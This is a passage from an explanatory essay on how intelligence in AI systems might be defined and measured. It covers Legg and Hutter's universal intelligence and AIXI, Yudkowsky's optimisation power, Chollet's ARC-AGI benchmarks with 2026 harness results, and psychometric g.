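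Testing whether a model uses a belief requires an intervention. If a researcher shifted the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommended a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that would be evidence that it had been using the belief. The small model discussed earlier is a borderline case, because its scores for YES and NO varied with the validity of the conclusion even though it always answered YES.

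Murray Shanahan and Emily Bender are among those who doubt that language models can have beliefs, even in principle. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it fundamentally just predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Likewise, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text.

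This answers Shanahan's argument, but shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have no representation that meets their conditions. They also set aside the objection that a model's words do not refer to anything because it has learned only from text. Someone who accepts that objection would deny that a model believes anything about Paris, even if it met all four conditions perfectly. Newell's account has the opposite consequence, because it attributes knowledge on the basis of behaviour.

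### What "the model knows p" should specify

Anyone who says a model knows a fact should name the model and say what help it had, such as time to reason, web access or the passage in which the fact appeared. They should also give the questions, including any reversed ones, and the share of right answers that counts as a pass. If the evidence comes from a probe, they should report how much it reveals beyond the model's outputs.

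Some claims about a language model need more evidence than correct answers. A researcher who says the model is justified has to identify the source or reasoning that produced its answer. A researcher who says it believes p has to show that p affects its choices and its answers to other questions, as the umbrella test would. Saying that it can tell knowledge from belief requires testing it on false beliefs, including the user's own.

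In the Oasis case, a researcher could report that a model answered each of the four questions correctly at least five times out of eight, without web access or time to reason. Other researchers could repeat that test without first agreeing on whether the model has beliefs.

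## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

Many researchers define intelligence as success in reaching goals, because a system can know a great deal and achieve very little. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula exact enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, and some of those theorems reveal weaknesses in the formula.

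### Legg and Hutter's formula

In this framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. An environment is the world or task the agent acts in, including the rule for scoring the agent. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player bets on how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The player's guesses are the actions, how the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward.

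The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Suppose a correct guess in the coin game earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so the expected total reward is 0.5 for an agent that always guesses "one" and 0.25 for an agent that always guesses "none".

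The cap also addresses how much weight to give later rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and 1 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, and with the cap, this is determined in each environment by the rate at which its rewards shrink.

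Legg and Hutter weight the environments because infinitely many environments can't have equal shares of a finite total. They chose weights that favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, and 10 is the right answer on IQ tests, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

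The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it excelled at chess, a fairly complex environment, but would fail almost everywhere else. A pocket calculator would do badly for the same reason. A basic learning program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It does better still if it also records its previous actions, because it can then learn, for example, that alternating between two buttons earns rewards.

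It is unknown how people would score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They point out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. This uncertainty is awkward for a definition of intelligence, since ordinary adults are among the few cases that everyone agrees are intelligent.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

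Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, which he called AIXI. It works in four steps:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with a starting weight of 2^(−K).
2. After each observation and reward, raise the weights of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. For every possible way of acting from now on, work out the expected reward under each hypothesis and average the results using the current weights.
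4. Take the first action of the best plan, then go back to step 2.

AIXI has the best average performance, but it doesn't win in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, because it was the better bet given the evidence.

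No computer can run AIXI, because its starting weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable. Even if the weights were known, the planning in step 3 would take far too long to carry out.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Kolmogorov complexity can vary by up to a constant between programming languages, or more exactly between the reference machines that run the programs. Complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of a few bits can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically small complexities to make the arithmetic easy.

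| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Complexity on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | 8 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | 5 |
| Score on machine 1 | 0.119 | 0.082 | | |
| Score on machine 2 | 0.032 | 0.142 | | |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, so A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 + 0.1/256, or 0.119, and beats B. On machine 2 the first environment has the smallest weight, and B wins easily, though neither agent has changed. An environment's complexity differs by at most five bits between the two machines, so its weight can change by a factor of up to 32. A translator between two real programming languages could easily take 100 bits, which allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

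Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change. They proposed keeping the reference machine simple and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The example gives this some support, since an agent that earned 0.9 in all three environments would beat both A and B on either machine. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure needs a constraint on the machine to be unbiased.

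Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that almost any ranking is possible without such a constraint. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, where a prior is the set of weights an agent starts with. The construction uses any policy a program could follow, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to that policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it receives nearly all the weight.

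An AIXI with this prior does nothing, because it expects any other action to be ruinous. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the threatening environment and the normal ones predict the same observations as long as it does nothing. If the threatening environment has 100 times the weight of all the others combined, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so AIXI will keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is higher.

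An AIXI like this can have an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on the original machine. Conversely, any policy that a program could follow, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some machine.

The problem arises because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior discourages exploring, it may never see the evidence that would correct that prior. A system that only predicts a sequence sees each correct answer whether or not it guessed it, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes.

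The obvious remedy is to ban unnatural machines, but no one has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One proposal is to require short translators to and from a standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard, and Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that the requirement is too weak. With the 100-to-1 threat, a translator that runs the original machine on the dogmatic one needs only about seven extra bits. A translator in the other direction mostly has to describe the original machine and the policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

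An ordinary programming language may still give sensible results. Researchers could agree on a simple machine in advance, so that everyone who used it would be measuring the same thing. But a claim that one agent has more universal intelligence than another is incomplete unless the machine is specified. Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among the measure's virtues, and eight years later a paper Hutter co-wrote called the measure "entirely subjective".

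### Incomputability and lookup tables

Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because it depends on K, which is not computable. Legg and Hutter answer that they were defining intelligence, not designing a test. They compare the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and accept that every test only approximates it.

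This is a fair reply, although it means that universal intelligence is not an operational definition. Legg and Hutter suggest deriving one by generating random programs, using them as environments, and weighting the agent's results by program length. The complexity measure would also have to count running time to be computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already used a measure of that kind in his C-Test, whose puzzles include continuing the series a, d, g, j. He tried it on people with reasonable results, but it tests only prediction and doesn't require anyone to act.

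The formula would also count Ned Block's table of stored conversations as intelligent, provided that the table did well in other environments too. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's first moves, covering every possible history up to some length, would score almost as high as AIXI itself, because late rewards add little to the total. Such a table exists mathematically, though nobody knows how to fill it in. Legg and Hutter accept that a machine like this is intelligent because they judge it by how well it works. This will not persuade readers who agree with Block that his table is no more intelligent than a toaster.

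### Whose goals?

An agent in this framework has a single goal, to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. This is flexible in the same way as training a dog with treats, where the trainer can reward almost any trick. But people and animals have goals of their own. A grandmaster who doesn't care about the points will score badly without being any worse at chess. The framework also doesn't separate solving a task from discovering what the task is, a difficulty that Legg and Hutter say is familiar from animal experiments.

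They concede part of this. The pain of touching something hot arises inside a person, so a more accurate framework would add a separate system that interprets the world and gives rewards. They don't let the agent control that system because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. The formula therefore measures how well an agent pursues goals that someone else has set. That suits a machine built to do what its owners want, but it is a poor way to find out what a cat can do when it pursues its own goals.

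### The appeal to Occam's razor

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They say that science finds the simple and the complex together, as when particles form galaxies and cells form animals. They also cite a recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which justifies preferring simple hypotheses as a way to learn well, without assuming that the truth is simple.

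Kolmogorov complexity gives simplicity an exact meaning only relative to a reference machine, and the choice of machine is arbitrary. The second complaint is harder to answer. Some decline in the weights is unavoidable if their total is finite. Only finitely many environments lie below any given level of complexity, so all the environments above some level must together have very little of the total weight. This holds whatever anyone believes about the universe, but it doesn't explain why each extra bit should halve the weight, or why the simplest environments should count for most.

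Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A sensible decision-maker first discards any option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Several options usually remain, with no uniquely best way to choose between them. This approach does not rank A and B across the three environments in the table, because each does better than the other in at least one of them.

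A ranking without weights could not place any agent above another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, someone can construct an environment that rewards one of them forever from that moment on and gives the other nothing. Without weights, then, a chess novice and AIXI would count as equally intelligent. Legg and Hutter say that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure because the theorem assumes equal weights. Dominitz and Manski still have good grounds for saying that the particular weights Legg and Hutter use lack support.

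### DeepMind's use of the measure

In June 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the formula in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose contributors include both Legg and Hutter. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal". They use it to ground an informal picture of intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the top, which lets them discuss how a system might move from human level to superintelligence without fixing an exact threshold for either.

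The score can serve that purpose without being calculated, just as an engineer can use the idea of a perfectly efficient engine without being able to build one. It is less useful for comparing two real systems, because the choice of reference machine can reverse their order. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may matter in practice. They also mention the complaint that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Researchers could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", but AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit. A softer version would keep every task and give more weight to the ones people care about, though both versions require someone to decide which tasks those are.

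The paper also warns against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method together, counting all the reward received from the first step onwards. In an exam written in English, a trained model would easily beat an AIXI with no previous exposure to the language, but only because the model had already been trained on English text. For a fair comparison, AIXI would have to receive the same training data first. A specialised algorithm might still do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to overtake it only once the set is broad enough.

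A trained model can be scored too, since the formula applies to any agent. But the score combines the abilities the model starts with and what it learns along the way, so two models with equal scores might differ greatly in how fast they learn.

Another shortcoming Genewein and colleagues list is that AIXI can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it can consider only computable worlds and is not itself computable. They report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for agents that are part of their environment, alongside others like them.

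### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his early writing on the risks of AI, proposed a measure that looks at outcomes instead of rewards. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a set of possible outcomes and the order in which an agent prefers them. It then asks how small a target the agent hit:

optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

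An agent that brings about its favourite of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has an optimisation power of 10 bits. If it gets its 32nd favourite instead, 32 outcomes are at least as good, so its optimisation power is 5 bits. An agent that picks at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a low score on one occasion is no evidence of skill.

The measure uses only the order of an agent's preferences. Yudkowsky wanted this because utilities have no natural scale. Doubling all of an agent's utilities doubles its average utility but leaves its preferences the same. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by capping every environment's rewards at 1. Counting ranks avoids it without a cap, but ignores how much better one outcome is than another.

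Like Legg and Hutter's score, the result depends on a prior choice, here the list of outcomes. Suppose a robot puts a box in the best of 1,024 places in a warehouse, which takes 10 bits. If the list mentions only which half of the building the box is in, the same act takes 1 bit. If it also includes a million places in the car park where nobody would want a box, the act takes almost 20 bits. A list can also leave out too much. Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that plucking the opponent's queen off the board is a creative solution outside the rules of chess, and a list of legal positions doesn't contain it.

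Real-world outcomes don't come in countable units either, so someone has to assign a probability to each region of possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. This deals with the car park, since a box left alone is unlikely to end up there. A boat also gets no credit for drifting where the current was taking it anyway. The default is still a choice, but people can often agree on what would have happened without the agent.

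They also need to know what the agent prefers. Otherwise, they could count any string of 30 coin tosses as a 30-bit achievement by supposing that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore requires that a claim about a mind's wishes and power shorten the total description of events. Naming the wished-for string takes as long as reporting the tosses, so supposing that a mind wanted it explains nothing. The same rule excludes the melting ice cube, which was a problem for Gershenson's definition, because saying that the ice wants to become water predicts nothing more than saying that it melts.

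A small target can be easy to hit, though. A commenter named Toby asked about two tasks, each requiring ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output must be a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success takes less optimisation power, yet this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can do.

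Yudkowsky replied that producing alternating bits would be the harder task for someone who could only try strings at random and be told yes or no. It seems easy because people immediately see the short program that generates the string. He concluded that the everyday idea of an impressive achievement has to be built from optimisation power and further facts about how people search. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it requires giving up the idea that more bits of optimisation power mean more intelligence.

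### The rich heir and natural selection

The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A dull heir with $10 million might buy the best of 1,024 houses, which takes 10 bits, while a clever tenant with $100,000 might find one in the top quarter, which takes 2. Another commenter on the post said that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, and the heir did benefit from good architects. But few people would say that inheriting the money made him more intelligent.

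Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than raw optimisation power. On this definition, an agent must also succeed in many kinds of task and must not waste resources. Dividing optimisation power by money spent gives the heir 1 bit per million dollars and the tenant 20, which correctly ranks the tenant above the heir.

Dividing bits by resources causes problems, however. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 with two trillion, their ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky thinks the second is probably better designed. Division also favors very cheap devices. A thermostat that gains a single bit for a cent's worth of electricity has a ratio of 100 million bits per million dollars. There is also no obvious way to add money, memory and time together. Hanson wanted to replace the ratio with a production function, which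 economists use to describe how output varies with each input. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work without market prices to value the inputs, but he admitted that his own division was "handwaving". He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the person. This approach fits ordinary usage better than dividing success by resources does, but it handles the case of the heir less well unless the test gives both house-hunters the same budget. Legg and Hutter's framework allows this, because an agent's starting money can be part of the environment.

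Natural selection is a harder case because nobody can equalise its resources with those of other optimisers afterwards. If outcomes are ranked by how well organisms survive and reproduce, hardly any arrangement of the atoms in a hawk does as well as a hawk that can fly, see and raise young, so natural selection has enormous optimisation power. It is not narrow either, having produced eyes, wings and immune systems. The only thing that counts against its intelligence is how much time and how many trials it used. Yudkowsky did not want it to look as intelligent as people, and argued that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to biology's.

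Nobody can run that contest, but a laboratory could run a small one by giving an engineer and a population of bacteria the same problem and the same number of trials. The engineer would probably win with a hundred trials each, but the bacteria might win with a trillion.

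## Intelligence as efficient learning

The engineer's advantage over the bacteria is the ability to learn a lot from a little, which some researchers regard as intelligence itself. Chollet (2019), then at Google, argued for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Skill at a single task is therefore weak evidence that a program is intelligent, because its developers may have produced that skill by building in knowledge of the task or training the program on a large amount of data.

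### Buying skill

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building the answers into it. Chollet says that if an engineer solves an IQ question and writes a program that prints the solution, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

They can also achieve it with data. A program could store millions of positions from a video game, each with a good move, and always play the move stored for the position most like the current one. With enough stored positions it would play very well, but it could not play any other game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were not very different from this. OpenAI's program Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

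### Chollet's formula

The formula scores a system over a chosen set of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

C is a curriculum, which is one possible course of practice. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system to the required skill level θ, and p(C) is the probability of each, so a system that often fails to learn scores lower. ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level.

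The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet calls the shortest program that does the task well enough the solution, and he measures each term relative to the solution's length.

- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already has before it practises.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that practice offers the system and that is still new to it, added up step by step.
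- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing when someone has both the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the practice cases perfectly.

Suppose two programs learn a card game whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Ten practice hands provide another 300 bits, and GD is 0.5. The fast learner learns from the ten hands in one pass, so its E is 0.3. The slow learner learns nothing until it has gone through the same hands six times. The information is new each time, so its E is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Both then play equally well. With the other terms set to 1, the fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the slow learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

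Chollet's formula correctly gives a pocket calculator a score of zero at multiplication, because the calculator starts with the whole solution and has nothing left to generalise. But nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar priors, giving them the same tasks, and seeing which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

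The 2024 commentary *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt is reasonable, because people call an old judge intelligent for the quality of her decisions, without asking how many cases it took her to learn to make them. Chollet would probably not mind, because he wanted a definition that would help researchers build more flexible systems and did not claim that his was the only true one.

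### Wang's definition

Pei Wang also treats learning as central to intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited hardware, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need timely answers, and that the system may meet things nobody prepared it for.

If intelligence is efficient learning, a program that no longer learns has no intelligence, however well it performs. This applies to a sorting program that follows the same steps on its millionth list as on its first, a chess program with fixed evaluation numbers, and a medical program that diagnoses patients better than any doctor but never changes. The medical example shows a real drawback of the definition, which departs from ordinary use because many people would call such a program intelligent.

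Chollet reaches a similar conclusion by separating the process that learns from the program it produces. If engineers train a neural network on a game and then freeze it, he attributes any intelligence to the training procedure, not to the frozen network. The two definitions treat computing power differently. In Chollet's formula, needing more information lowers a system's score but using more computation does not, so a system could think for a thousand years between moves without penalty. Wang's definition requires a system to work with limited resources, which excludes AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, because AIXI has unlimited computing power.

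### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considers innate in people, such as that objects persist, that some objects pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work.

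*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, used brute-force search to solve about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

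Some of the progress on these tests may come from extensive training on similar puzzles rather than more efficient learning. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on millions of them. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that leading models have learned from a dense sample of such puzzles, whether or not their makers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nothing in the prompt had explained the test's colour code.

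ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers rejected a new game as too similar to an existing one if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They also had a program press keys at random up to a million times to check that luck alone would not get a player past the tutorial.

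The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with the median for people who completed the same level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that this ratio is squared, so a player who takes 80 actions where the human median is 40 earns a quarter of the credit. *Schema* (2026) adds that later levels count for more, and that 25 of the games are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

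A typical person would therefore score well below 100 per cent. Players who fail a level score nothing for it, and many who finish take more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

### Astra's two scores

When the test came out, the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

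With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote between moves. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness.

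In another run with the adapter, Astra scored 98.6 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. On average, it needed about half as many actions per level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still separate people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

The gap between the harnesses shrank to about 30 percentage points for OpenAI's next version of Astra, but it was almost 48 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The December scores are from Faisal.

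| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

"Efficient" here refers only to the number of actions. The game pauses while the model reasons, and the score does not depend on how much reasoning it does, so the test does not check Wang's condition that a system must answer in time. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if averaged over 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize notes that most of this paid for their time, and that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. On the earlier puzzle tests, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy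 could differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Where the system ends

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the adapter's contribution to Astra's score, because the adapter contained no knowledge of the games and mainly let the model keep its own thoughts. In July, OpenAI had given its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol the same two advantages on the public games. They raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, a large gain that still left it far below Astra's result.

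Which harness is better depends on the comparison. A common harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The adapter is closer to the conditions under which people play, since they remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A good human player would also do worse with only brief notes kept between moves.

Wang's definition depends even more on the boundary. Astra's network does not change while it plays, so by his condition the network alone has no intelligence, but the network together with its notes does learn. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry with a clear division of this kind. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then record the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. The network was not trained on the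 test games and did not change during play, yet the system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard.

The boundary also has to be fixed in time. ARC-AGI-3 starts counting at the first move of a game, so it leaves out everything the human testers had learned in their lives and everything Astra learned in pretraining, the long initial training on large amounts of data. This is a sensible way to measure how fast each can learn a new game today, but it does not measure how much experience each needed to become that fast.

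Chollet's formula counts pretraining either way, but the result depends on when the evaluation starts. Pretraining is experience if the system being evaluated is the training procedure, but if the system is the trained model, whatever pretraining taught it about the task is part of its priors. The slow card player scored 0.25 when its sixty hands of practice counted as experience. If it had played them before the evaluation began, it would have started with the solution, and its score for the card game would have been zero.

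Chollet's treatment of priors is also hard to apply to pretrained models. He wants to count a system's initial knowledge against it, but not its built-in strategies for learning, because those strategies are the intelligence he is trying to measure. He admits that the line between them is subjective. Pretraining probably gives a model both. For example, it may learn facts about mazes and also the habit of testing one guess at a time. An evaluator who excludes pretraining ignores knowledge that Chollet would count against the model, while one who includes it also counts learning strategies that he would exclude. Either choice can be defended, so two evaluators who accept all the numbers in the table may still disagree about Astra.

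### What passing the test proves

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also called Astra's result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robustly Astra can model new environments.

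*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) warns that this whole family of tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had not established whether success on his puzzles predicts success at anything else. He compared his hopes for them to Allen Newell's unfulfilled hope in 1973 that work on chess would lead to broad mental abilities.

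ARC Prize is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can invent new ideas. To a critic, this looks like moving the goalposts, which is an old complaint. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a program did something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

Chollet argues that people infer intelligence from a machine's skill at a task, although that inference works only for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A machine can play well without that ability, so its skill at a task is evidence of intelligence only if the task is to learn many new skills.

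This answer works well for chess but is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, which its designers built to measure exactly that kind of learning. The designers can still say that their definition of AGI has stayed the same and that each test samples only some of the skills it covers. But the ARC Prize Foundation also calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". If the gap moves by definition, no result could show that a machine had closed it. A critic can reasonably ask the Foundation to say, before the next test begins, which results would be enough to show this.

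## Intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

The ARC-AGI tests sample one ability, and Chollet had not established that success on them predicts success at anything else. For humans, psychologists have long had evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on this research to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They listed these abilities and scored two OpenAI models on them, with 100 per cent meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

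### Correlated scores and the factor g

People with large vocabularies tend to have better memories, work faster and find it easier to picture a shape rotated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. On an IQ-style scale, where 100 is average and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, someone who scored 115 on one test would on average score about 107 on another.

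Because people's scores on different mental tests correlate, a single number can summarise much of the variation. Researchers calculate the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people, and call it g, for general intelligence. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, g accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.45) / 10 of the variation, or about half. In studies of people, it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that g also predicts school results, job performance and health, and that the g from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the g from another.

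None of this shows what causes g. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. But g may have no single cause. It may only summarize performance across many tests, as a price index summarizes many prices without causing them to rise.

Because g summarises differences within a population, nobody can calculate it from the scores of a single person or machine. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed using "AGI" in this sense, to mean that abilities correlate positively across AI systems. A group of weak chatbots would then have general intelligence if those slightly better at arithmetic were also slightly better at spelling. This is consistent with psychology, where g appears among people of every level of ability, but it doesn't help with the dispute over Astra, which is about how capable one system is.

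### Abilities that reinforce one another

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation of the correlations that needs no general ability. On their account, called mutualism, abilities help one another to grow. A child who reads well learns more mathematics from books, and the mathematics then makes science books easier to read. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one settles at

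final level = own limit + 0.25 × final level of the other

where the limit is how far the ability would develop without help. A child with limits of 15 and 15 ends up at 20 and 20. A child with limits of 30 and 15 ends up at 36 and 24, so an advantage in the first ability has also raised the second by a fifth. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount from child to child, the final levels correlate at 0.47, close to the human average. A stronger or weaker link would give a different figure.

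Godfrey Thomson had explained the correlations differently in 1916, proposing that every test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. Correlations alone can't show which account is right, because all of them predict that scores will correlate, but interventions might. If g were a single cause, such as the brain's processing speed, improving it should raise every score at once. Under mutualism, training one ability should gradually improve the others that depend on it.

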